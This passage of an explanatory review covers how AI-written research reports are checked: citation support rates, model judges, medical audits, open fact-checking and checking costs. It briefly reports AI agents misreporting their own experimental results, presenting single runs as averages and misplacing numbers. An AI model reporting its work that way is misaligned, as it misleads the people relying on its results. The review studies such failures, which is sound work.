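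This explanation is plausible, but much depends on the judge. Onweller and colleagues do not name the model they used. They calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but do not report how often they agreed with it. The judge could only pass or fail each claim, and a claim failed if the source contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. An agent's correct citation could therefore fail because the software had extracted the page badly.

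The judge may also not have seen the whole source. For the topic check, the software cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a limit for the factual check, but their published algorithm passes the same stored page text to both checks. If the limit applied to both, some claims failed because their evidence came after the cutoff. This could also explain part of the fall, if agents that search longer cite longer documents.

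The same group later tested how well models do this job in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They planted errors in about 60% of the cited claims in one long report on 25 subjects. In one case, the report called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Six models labelled the 624 pairs of claim and source, and a person reviewed every label. The eight models tested rejected at least about 86% of the claims with each type of planted error, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the source did support.

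A judge this strict would make every agent look worse, but it would not by itself produce a fall. The share of pairs that a judge rejects is

rejected = e × recall + (1 − e) × false alarm rate

where e is the true share of unsupported pairs. At two tool calls, the judge rejected only 21.4% of GPT-5.4's pairs, so its false alarm rate there can hardly have been higher than that. Suppose it was 20%, with a recall of 95%, at every setting. The true support rate would then have fallen from 98% to 16%, an even larger drop than the reported one. Strictness can explain the fall only if the judge made more false alarms on the reports that took more searching.

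The scoring rule is one possible reason. The judge compared each claim with one source at a time. If a sentence combines facts from three pages and cites all three, each page supports only part of it, so all three checks can fail even though the sentence is accurate. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more sentences like this. Judging all of a sentence's sources together would avoid the problem.

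The result for Opus 4.6 is also less certain because the samples seem to be small. Onweller and colleagues do not give the number of pairs, but the percentages at 70 tool calls would fit 47 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The drop for GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. It is good evidence that citations can get worse as a model searches more, but not that each extra search makes them worse, because more than half of the drop came between 2 and 10 calls, and a third between 100 and 150.

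### Wrong source or no source

When a pair fails, either no source supports the claim or the agent has cited the wrong one. Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, separate these cases with two grids that have a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid S, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Then

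citation accuracy = sum of (C × S) / sum of C

with the multiplication done cell by cell. In their example, an answer has seven citations, of which four are accurate (57%). Two of the three bad citations belong to a statement that none of the sources supports. The third belongs to a statement that another source on the list does support, so moving the citation would fix it.

In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI search engines and deep research agents. They report citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. The agent based on GPT-5 did best, at 79.1%, followed by agents from You.com (72.3%), Microsoft (62.1%) and Perplexity (58.0%). Google's Gemini agent scored 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. GPT-5 with ordinary search scored 31.4%, below the reported range.

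These results are close to the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for frontier models, although the two studies used different questions and systems. But Venkit and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5, as the judge, and on 100 test pairs its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. It may also have favoured the GPT-5 agent. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both tests, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

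Moving a citation often helps less in practice than in the example. Goo and colleagues tested a system that looks for a better passage whenever a citation fails. In a set of questions with known answers, a simple word-matching method ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But in real answers from research agents, most of the claims that failed had no support in any of the retrieved passages.

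### Support in medical answers

SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, automatically audits the web pages that models cite for medical answers. Stanford HAI's *generating medical errors genai and erroneous medical references* describes its three measures: the share of links that work, the share of statements that at least one source in the answer supports, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources for comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues, the audit found that half or more of the answers were not fully supported. This standard is demanding because a single unsupported statement fails the whole answer. If each statement has a 93% chance of support, a ten-statement answer has only about a 48% chance of passing.

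In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter requirement, that models back each claim with an exact quotation so that a clinician could check it without opening the source. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention the 12th week.

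Most of these claims had support in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, but it quoted too little of the evidence. When another model searched those sections, it found enough evidence to raise the supported share to 85.1%. Population errors, like the one about kidney disease, made up only 9 of Opus 5's 401 failures. The system here supplied relevant guideline sections, so these errors may be more common when an agent has to find its own sources.

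An answer can also be right without support from its source. Liang and colleagues asked three models to assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the results. On a simplified two-way scale, the models agreed with Cochrane reviewers 90% to 98% of the time, but the judge found support in the trial report for only 60% to 65% of their answers. The judge read only five short passages for each answer, so it may have missed some support elsewhere in the report. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, even in correct answers.

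### How far to trust a model's verdict

All the rates above come from model judges, and a different judge can give a very different rate. Goo and colleagues ran five automatic judges on the same answers from research agents. The most lenient judge rated about 3% of citations unsupported, and the strictest up to 18%. The researchers also tested the judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled.

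| Judge | Unsupported pairs flagged | Supported pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

The strict judges caught nearly all the errors but rejected at least half of the labelled pairs in which the source supported the claim. These error rates do not apply to the agents' answers. DeBERTa-NLI flagged at most 18% of the agents' citations, so it cannot have rejected 75% of the supported ones, as it did with the labelled pairs. The labelled pairs were evidently harder to judge, perhaps because agents tend to stay closer to the wording of their sources. A judge's error rate on a benchmark is therefore a poor basis for correcting its results on real reports.

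The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. On 300 cited sentences from the agents, a second judge accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that the first had flagged. A published support rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used and what instructions it was given.

Comparisons with people also give mixed results. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a model and clinicians agreed on citation accuracy in 24 of 30 assessments of medical case reports, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used had higher kappas, 0.81 and 0.86 against two human annotators, but both annotators were authors of the study. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with annotators on 80% to 95% of claims.

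Model judges can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model checked the same claims and agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had passed a claim that the researchers rejected. Leung and colleagues found that model judges were too strict, but they used planted errors and different instructions. Anyone using a model judge should therefore check by hand some of the pairs it passes and some it flags.

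Human judges also make mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and GPT-4o verdicts on answers from 45 systems. The two disagreed mainly about partial support, and some of the human errors came from careless reading. A second person who reviewed the disagreements without knowing who had given which verdict agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first human judge.

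Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an unreliable judge safely. The judge gives each pair a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. The checker collects n pairs that people have found unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and flags every new pair that scores no higher than the kth, where

k = (n + 1) × (target recall), rounded up

With 99 known errors and a target of 90%, k is 90. The rule then has at least a 90% chance of catching a new error, if new errors resemble the known ones. Goo and colleagues set the threshold using claims paired with irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are easy to recognise. But the same threshold caught only 37% of more realistic errors, in which the passage was on topic but did not support the claim.

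### Paywalls, secondary citations and misplaced numbers

A simple verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" can mislead when the checker cannot read the source. Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the web pages, because of paywalls or dead links, and left them out of their calculations. Including them as unsupported would have counted the checker's lack of access as the agents' error. But leaving them out means that the accuracy rate covers only the pages that the software could open, and much medical research is behind paywalls. An abstract is not a safe substitute for the full text. A claim whose source could not be read should be marked "not checked", and someone with library access should read the source.

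Comparing a claim with its cited source can miss errors in secondary citations, where the source is reporting another study's finding. Suppose a review article misreports the trial by Harlow and Singh, and an AI-written report repeats the mistake and cites the review. A checker who compares only the report with the review will find full support, because the review does contain the claim. To catch the error, the checker has to notice that the review is reporting someone else's finding and then read the original trial. Studies of human authors often count secondary citations as errors, but none of the audits of AI text described here counts them separately. The audits' support rates may therefore include some claims that the original studies do not support.

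Numbers are easy to misattribute and hard to check by searching. If a trial found 3.1 cramps a week with placebo and 1.6 with the drug, a report may give 3.1 as the result for the drug. A search of the paper for "3.1" will find it, and a hurried checker may not notice that it is the placebo result.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments against the agents' files. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a different experiment or a single run presented as an average, and only six had no source. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but in the files it was a time in seconds. Checking only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

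Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the original only if its labels match the text well enough and better than those of all ten alternatives. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also correct, so a person has to check them before calling them errors. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, confirmed more of the correct numbers but also accepted about three times as many misplaced ones.

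These files were the agents' own results, not published studies, so the rates may not apply to literature reviews. But a clinical paper can also contain hundreds of numbers, many of them similar. For each number in a claim, the checker should find the table cell or sentence it came from and confirm the group, outcome, time point and unit.

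## Checking claims that no single cited source settles

A claim can match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had three AI tools each write a synthesis of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles do too, so anyone who checked the claim against them would have passed it. But in the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Reviewers who knew the literature noticed the mistake.

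### Why a supported claim can be wrong

A cited source may be out of date. Habel and colleagues found in 2011 that ADHD drugs did not raise adults' risk of serious acute cardiovascular events. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use this case to show how a claim can match its source but not the current evidence. The newer studies measured broader outcomes, so the 2011 finding may still hold, but the evidence no longer supports a flat statement that the drugs are safe for the heart. Retracted papers are a more extreme case. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) points out that readers may miss a retraction because they are using a copy archived before it happened.

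Other studies may disagree with the cited source. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) presents 3,602 questions, each with about four abstracts, and separates real conflicts from apparent ones. For real conflicts, the reviewers chose the better-supported answer, for example by preferring randomised trials to preliminary findings. If a report cites only the weaker study, its wrong answer will still pass a check of whether the source supports it.

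Some claims combine findings from several papers. Huang and colleagues describe reports that rank one method above another although no study has compared the two. In another report, an AI agent claimed that the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty was reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. An expert checked recent surveys of the field, which described the approach as promising, but there was little systematic comparison with the alternatives, so the expert marked the claim inconclusive.

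All these claims need an open check, in which the checker looks for evidence on both sides and weighs it. Huang and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. They count the whole sentence as contradicted if a reliable source refutes one part and nothing equally strong supports that part. Otherwise, they count it as inconclusive.

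In the imaginary tesmoline review, the claim that the drug halves the number of cramps passes a support check, because Harlow and Singh did find that. An open check would turn up the much larger 2022 trial that found no effect, and the claim would fail if that trial is at least as well designed. *CompareDR* (2026), a test for deep research reports, keeps the two verdicts separate. Its judge rates the citation using only the original source, then rates the truth of the claim using all the evidence. Separate verdicts help a writer decide whether to find a new source for a true claim or rewrite a false one that is cited accurately.

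### How well specialists do it

Huang and colleagues tested whether specialists could judge such claims reliably. They recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in their field, such as control theory or public health. Each student wrote six research questions, and three deep research agents answered them with reports. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test covers 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part. The researchers selected about 40 claims per report, based on importance and risk of error, and the students judged them.

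About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. To make a false one, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report. One sentence listed perseverance among the factors associated with better listening scores in people learning a language on Duolingo. In the altered version, perseverance was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence. Another alteration swapped the findings of two papers. The true test claims were narrow, cited statements that a language model and then a person had checked against the source. This design needs little expertise, since confirming that an alteration made a sentence false is much easier than establishing whether an ordinary claim is true.

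The researchers planned four false claims for every true one, but the final set had 120 false and 23 true. The students knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

Without an agent's help, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Marking every claim false would have scored 84%. The students must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims, depending on how many of the true ones they got right.

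The experts' 40% error rate on the hidden claims does not carry over to ordinary reports. Only 27% of the other claims in the test were unsupported, so a checker who tends to accept claims would do better on a normal report than on the hidden set. The hidden claims are also an imperfect test of open checking, because in all three examples that Huang and colleagues print, reading the source cited in the original sentence would expose the alteration. The low score may therefore be due as much to fatigue and haste as to the difficulty of judging a whole literature. In a pilot, the researchers had found that attention faded over long sessions and that a single hard claim could take hours.

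### Judging an agent's evidence

In three further rounds, the students judged evidence that AI agents had collected. An agent checked every claim, and wherever it disagreed with the current verdict, it submitted its own with reasons and sources. The student accepted the new verdict only if the agent's case was stronger than the existing one. The students knew that both they and the agents made mistakes, but they didn't know how good each agent was. Huang and colleagues call the procedure Audit-then-Score because they score an agent only after someone has settled its disputes.

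The first agent was SmolAgents, a general-purpose system running on GPT-4.1. The second was DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent, also running on GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first agent, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The table shows how verdicts changed. Its totals match the first round, and its counts follow from the published percentages.

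| Student at first | Agent | Student afterwards | Claims (of 143) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.0% |

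The agent was right about 104 claims (73%), more than the students got right alone. Students changed to the correct verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent was right, and it misled them in just 4 of the 23 cases where only they were right. Together, the students and the agent therefore did better than either had alone.

The procedure is weakest when the student and the agent make the same mistake. This happened with 16 claims, and none improved, because there was no disagreement to settle. Such an error remains until a later agent disputes it. Huang and colleagues also report no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so part of the gain may come from checking the claims a second time.

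Agents could also replace the students as judges. When one agent judged another's verdicts, the resulting verdicts were always more accurate than the original ones. Accuracy differed little whether the weaker agent judged the stronger or the other way round, which suggests that finding the evidence is harder than weighing it.

In a simulation where the students reviewed a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%, almost as high as when they reviewed all of them. When they reviewed a quarter, it was 76.2%.

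### What the checking agent does

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to understand the sentence being checked in context. It then writes up to five search queries to cover different parts of the literature, runs them on Google and has a cheaper model summarise each document. A summary may omit a detail needed for the verdict, so the agent next searches each document for answers to specific follow-up questions. If the evidence is still insufficient, it runs a second round of searches. Finally, it gives a verdict and a written rationale. A cheaper version checks several related claims together, using the same searches and documents for all of them.

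Older automatic checkers such as SAFE and VeriScore split the text into small facts and compare each one with the short extracts a search engine returns. Huang and colleagues tested four of these checkers and two general research agents on the same 621 claims.

| Checker | Accuracy | Errors caught (approx.) | False alarm rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | Negligible |
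| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 61% | 49% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 59% | 42% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 86% | 42% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | 77.9% | 62% | 12% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one at a time | 83.4% | 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
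| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, one at a time | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not given |

All but the last row used GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues give precision and recall for supported claims, and those figures imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported. The two middle columns follow from that. (For SmolAgents, the published precision and recall fit the accuracy only if they are swapped, which the table assumes.)

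Accepting every claim without checking would have scored about 61%, and all four older checkers scored lower. They often treated a claim as unsupported when the search extracts did not confirm it, but the evidence in research papers is rarely in one quotable sentence. GPT-Researcher instead accepted sources on roughly the right topic, so it passed most of the errors.

Grouping lowers the share of errors caught from about 76% to 56%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss from grouping as minor, and accuracy falls by only seven points, but the share of errors caught matters more to someone who wants to find the errors. Groups of ten are therefore better suited to a first pass than to a final check.

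DeepFact-Eval's lead may also be somewhat inflated. Its own evidence helped persuade the students in the last two rounds, so the test partly scored it against verdicts it had influenced. On three older sets of claims, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6%, 82.0% and 55.0% of the time. The researchers rechecked disagreements and concluded that many of the labels were faulty. In the set with the lowest agreement, experts relabelled 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the original label or the agent's verdict, and they agreed with the agent on 28. But nobody rechecked the claims where the agent and the label agreed, so the rechecking could raise the agent's score but not lower it.

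An open check may have to go beyond the cited paper to the earlier study it describes, as one of DeepFact-Eval's failures shows. A report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts, and cited a paper that attributes this proposal to an earlier study. The agent found the passage in the cited paper and passed the claim. A human checker read the earlier study and found that it had used existing language models as judges and had not trained new ones.

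### Tracing uncited claims to earlier evidence

Some uncited claims don't need a literature search, because writers often cite a source once and then draw on it for several sentences, so the evidence may already be in the report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for it there. A language model splits the report into claims and sorts them into six types, shown here with examples adapted from the paper.

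| Type | Where the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cited in the sentence | Layered solar cells exceed 45% efficiency [1] |
| B | Cited earlier in the same section | The layered structure explains the improvement |
| C | Cited in a previous section | These findings confirm earlier solar-cell studies |
| D | Not applicable: summary or signpost | This paper has reviewed recent advances |
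| E | None needed | Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy |
| F | None given | These panels last 50 years without degradation |

For types B and C, the model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on and checks the claim against their sources as well as its own:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

Here C(s) is the set of sources cited in sentence s, r₁, r₂ and so on are the sentences that s depends on, and V(s) is the full set of sources to check. The second solar claim has no citation, so C(s) is empty, but it depends on the first claim, so V(s) contains source 1.

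Han and colleagues tested this on 131 claims that the model had correctly sorted into types B and C. About 71% of the sources the model traced were correct, and it found 74% of the correct sources. A simpler method, which collects every citation near the claim, scored 68% and 80% on the same measures with a narrow window, and 56% and 93% with a wide one. Tracing saves reading but misses more sources, and a missed source can make a sound claim look unsupported. Sorting the claims also introduces errors. The best model scored 69 out of 100 for sorting on a measure that combines precision and recall.

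This is still a support check, extended to sentences without citations. It can show that the cited studies do not directly support calling tesmoline a good "first treatment", but it cannot find a comparison of treatments published elsewhere. Type F claims lower a report's score for evidence coverage, but the system does not search for evidence on them, so they still need an open check.

### What a report leaves out

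A report can pass all these checks and still mislead by omission, as the tesmoline paragraph would if it left out the larger trial. *DRBench Pro* (2026) separates the support for a report's claims from the coverage of its subject. To measure coverage, someone has to decide what the report should have contained.

One way is to have experts list what an adequate report must include. For each of DEER's 50 tasks, one expert wrote a list and a second reviewed it. The list for a mathematical topic has 12 items, including an example where the method under discussion fails. A language model then uses the list as a guide to score the report from 1 to 10 on a fixed set of criteria. Five deep research systems scored between 4.1 and 4.7 for fulfilling the request, which includes completeness. The models' overall scores correlated better with those of human experts when the models had the lists, with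 an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same criteria without them. *DRBench Pro* instead arranges the expected knowledge as a tree and scores a report on breadth and depth.

Another way is to compare the report with a literature that someone has already searched thoroughly, as Liu, Jin and colleagues did with Cochrane reviews. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find the peer-reviewed articles that mention the Spanish plume. The best tool found 42 of the 102 articles in a published review, and all five together found 57. Many of the missing articles mention the term only in passing, so their absence matters little, but each tool found only between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it in substance.

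Limited access to articles explained much of the gap. When two of the tools could use a university library login, one went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79. A checker with library access should therefore repeat the search, especially for older papers and articles in subscription journals.

In the synthesis task, the expert reviewers found all three tools overconfident about where the literature agrees, even though the tools had the full text of all 102 articles and instructions not to claim a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. One tool wrote of "absolute consensus". *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found a similar tendency in single sentences, where language models given the same context as a human author wrote less critically about the cited work.

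To measure one-sidedness directly, Venkit and colleagues took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies, and worded them to favour one side. One question was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers was 54.7% for the agent based on GPT-5, 63.1% for those from You.com and Perplexity, 80.1% for Google's and 94.8% for Microsoft's. The GPT-5 agent gave one-sided answers even to opposite versions of the same question, which suggests that the wording influenced its answers more than the evidence did.

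The measure is crude because an answer can pass with a single sentence for the other side, however much evidence it leaves out. An answer can also fail for being one-sided when nearly all the evidence points one way. A better test would compare the balance of evidence in the report with the balance in the literature.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) comes closer to this. An agent's early findings influence what it searches for next and when it stops, so the documents it reads are a selective sample. The paper scores which way the evidence in each document points, then uses the scores of the documents an agent read to estimate the average score for a larger pool of candidates. On questions from systematic reviews, correcting for selective reading brought the estimate 9.2% closer to the pool's true average than a plain average of those scores did. On searches by a public research agent,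 the improvement was 60.1%. The correction covers only documents in the pool, so it would not account for a trial missing from it.

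## How checking effort grows with claims and sources

A longer report takes longer to check, but the three checks grow at different rates. Existence checks depend on the number of references. Support checks depend on how many different sources there are and how many claims cite them. Open checks depend on how many claims remain unsettled after the checker has read the cited sources. Adding these up gives a rough estimate:

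total time = (references × existence time) + (distinct sources × reading time) + (claim-source pairs × comparison time) + (unsettled claims × open-check time)

Reading time here is the time spent obtaining a source and learning what it studied. Comparison time is the time spent finding the passage relevant to one claim and judging whether it supports that claim.

### A worked example

Suppose a literature review has 60 references, each to a different source, with 150 claim-source pairs and 20 unsettled claims. The minutes in the table are illustrative.

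| Step | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | 60 references | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| Reading | 60 sources | 5 | 300 | 25% |
| Comparison | 150 pairs | 3 | 450 | 37% |
| Open check | 20 claims | 20 | 400 | 33% |
| Total | | | 1,210 | 100% |

The whole job takes just over 20 hours, only one of which is spent looking for fabricated references.

The open-check time is the least certain of the four. A hard claim can take hours. If two of the 20 took three hours each, the total would rise by 320 minutes.

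If the report doubles in length and everything else stays in proportion, the total checking time doubles too. Adding citations also increases it, even if the report makes no new claims. For example, if the 150 pairs come from 100 claims with an average of 1.5 sources each, citing three of the same 60 sources for every claim would produce 300 pairs and add 450 minutes of comparison. The number of comparisons needed to check every source against every other for contradictions grows faster still, from 1,770 for 60 sources to 7,140 for 120, so an open check has to start from particular claims.

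### What makes checking cheaper

The formula counts reading time once per source, which assumes that the checker handles all the claims citing a source together. A checker who works through the report in order, and forgets each source before it comes up again, would do 150 readings instead of 60 and need 450 more minutes. Sorting the pairs by source avoids this with almost no effort. Grouping claims also saves work for AI agents. Huang and colleagues' agent processed 82% less text per claim when it checked related claims in groups of ten than when it checked them one at a time, but it also missed more errors.

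Citing the exact page or table that contains the evidence saves time on both reading and comparison. If every citation did this, reading might take one minute per source and comparison two minutes per pair, which would cut the total from 1,210 minutes to 820. Peer reviewers seem to need this kind of help. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 reviewers, and 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. More than a third said it was unclear why authors had cited a particular source.

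A pointer can also mislead. In the imaginary tesmoline review, a checker who followed a pointer to Okafor's table of side effects would skip the methods section, where Okafor excludes patients with kidney disease. Pointers are safest for narrow claims, such as a single number, and even then the checker needs to know who was in the study.

Automated lookup saves the least time in this example. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports that software audited 916 references in about 90 minutes, or about six seconds each, and cut audit time by 95% to 98%. At that speed, looking up 60 references takes six minutes and saves 54 of the 1,210 minutes, less than 5%. The reported cut implies that a person would need two to five minutes per reference, which is enough time to look up a paper but hardly enough to read it.

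Software can also do part of the support check. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the cited claims from a manuscript, downloads the sources, finds the relevant passages and suggests verdicts. Clicking on a passage opens the cited paper at that point. The manuscripts had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims. The tool took a median of 11 minutes, and usually spent most of that time finding and downloading sources.

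But in a separate test, the tool could get the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine, and more than half of the missing papers had no free copy. If the example were a biomedical review, a person would still have to obtain and read 39 of the 60 sources, leaving about 490 of the 750 minutes of support checking. The tool's verdicts also matched human ones only 71% of the time, mostly because it labelled claims "partially supported" that the person labelled "supported".

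### Measured times

Three minutes per comparison is close to what one study measured. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators each judged the same 1,952 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. One claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The 5,856 judgments took 294 hours, or three minutes each. Each claim took nine minutes of work in total and cost about $7.50.

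This task was easier than checking research papers, so three minutes is probably too low an estimate for a scientific source. For almost every claim, software had already collected up to ten web pages from approved sites, and the annotators stopped as soon as they could decide. Niwa and colleagues left out PDFs because reading documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much. Annotators could also answer that the pages did not settle the matter, and this was the final verdict for 29% of the claims.

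Checking a claim against a whole literature takes much longer. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to check 944 claims from 20 research reports, or at least 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of checking. They had chosen important and risky claims, so an average sentence might take less time. In a pilot, a specialist in one branch of language model research was often slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about a neighbouring branch.

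The later rounds, in which experts judged evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the current verdict, took much less effort. The table covers the 621 claims in the main test set, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Time per claim, compared with first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 100% |
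| First agent | 361 | 21.1% | 55% |
| Second agent | 247 | 7.7% | 30% |
| Third agent | 182 | 5.7% | 30% |

The experts had fewer claims to check each time, and they spent less time on each claim. Their accuracy on hidden test claims also rose. But they were seeing the same reports for the second, third and fourth time, so some of the saving comes from familiarity. A new checker who received the same evidence would probably save less.

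*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) timed whole peer reviews with and without AI help. Its system splits a research paper into claims and checks them against the literature, the paper's derivations and, where possible, the authors' code. It then gives the reviewer a report that links each verdict to its evidence. Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers. Each paper received three reviews from different students: one without help, one with a report from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one with a FactReview report.

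| Help | Minutes per paper | Known problems found | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 |
| Codex report | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| FactReview report | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

The times include reading the AI's report and checking its evidence, but not the time the AI needed to produce it. The students with FactReview reports were faster and found more, which is a strong result for such a small group. The 36 papers came from a set of 60 that averaged 122 claims each, so checking every claim in 25 minutes would have left about 12 seconds per claim. The students must have used the report to decide where to look.

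Any problem that FactReview missed could therefore easily go unnoticed. In a wider test on 300 papers, it labelled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported. The list of known problems may also favour FactReview, because the annotators who compiled it started from claims that the system's own software had extracted.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of the time spent on a complete literature assessment. Thirteen climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to assess the stability of AMOC, a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents. Over five weeks and 104 versions, they turned AI drafts into a report of about 7,900 words, drawing on 79 papers. They logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work.

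That is more than twice the 20 hours in the worked example, but it covers planning and writing as well as checking. More than half of the sentences in the final report had no counterpart in the AI's draft. The log is also approximate, since it may include some idle time and misses any work outside the tool. The scientists, who are co-authors of the study, estimated that a comparable task would normally take 100 to 200 hours, but there was no comparison group.

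The times for individual sections suggest how much time sharing sources can save. The section on evidence that the currents are slowing took almost 15 hours and ended up with 31 references. The conclusion ended up with 18 but took only 45 minutes, perhaps because the scientists already knew many of those papers. Together, the six sections had 95 references to 79 different papers.

Some of the most important corrections came from the scientists' knowledge of the wider literature. The AI's draft claimed "full scientific consensus" that the currents are weakening, and the scientists contradicted that claim. They also lowered the draft's stated confidence that human activity is the cause, from medium to low. Comparing each sentence with its cited source might not have prompted either change.

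### How much checking is worthwhile

The formula gives the cost of checking everything once, to a fixed standard. A checker can also spend more or less time on each item. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from the mathematics of search to work out the best amount. A draft contains an error with probability q. If the error is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

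chance of finding it = 1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error. If k is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86%, and fifteen finds 95%. Each further five minutes finds the same share of a shrinking remainder.

Suppose an error takes R minutes to repair if the checker finds it, and costs c minutes later if it escapes. One more minute of checking then saves, on average,

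q × (c − R)/k × exp(−V/k) minutes

The checker should stop when this falls to one minute, which happens at

V = k × ln(q/t), where t = k/(c − R)

If the error rate q is below the threshold t, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, k is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error wastes ten hours and t is 0.85%. The table applies the formula to different error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Chance of finding the error | Drafts with an escaped error |
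|---|---|---|---|
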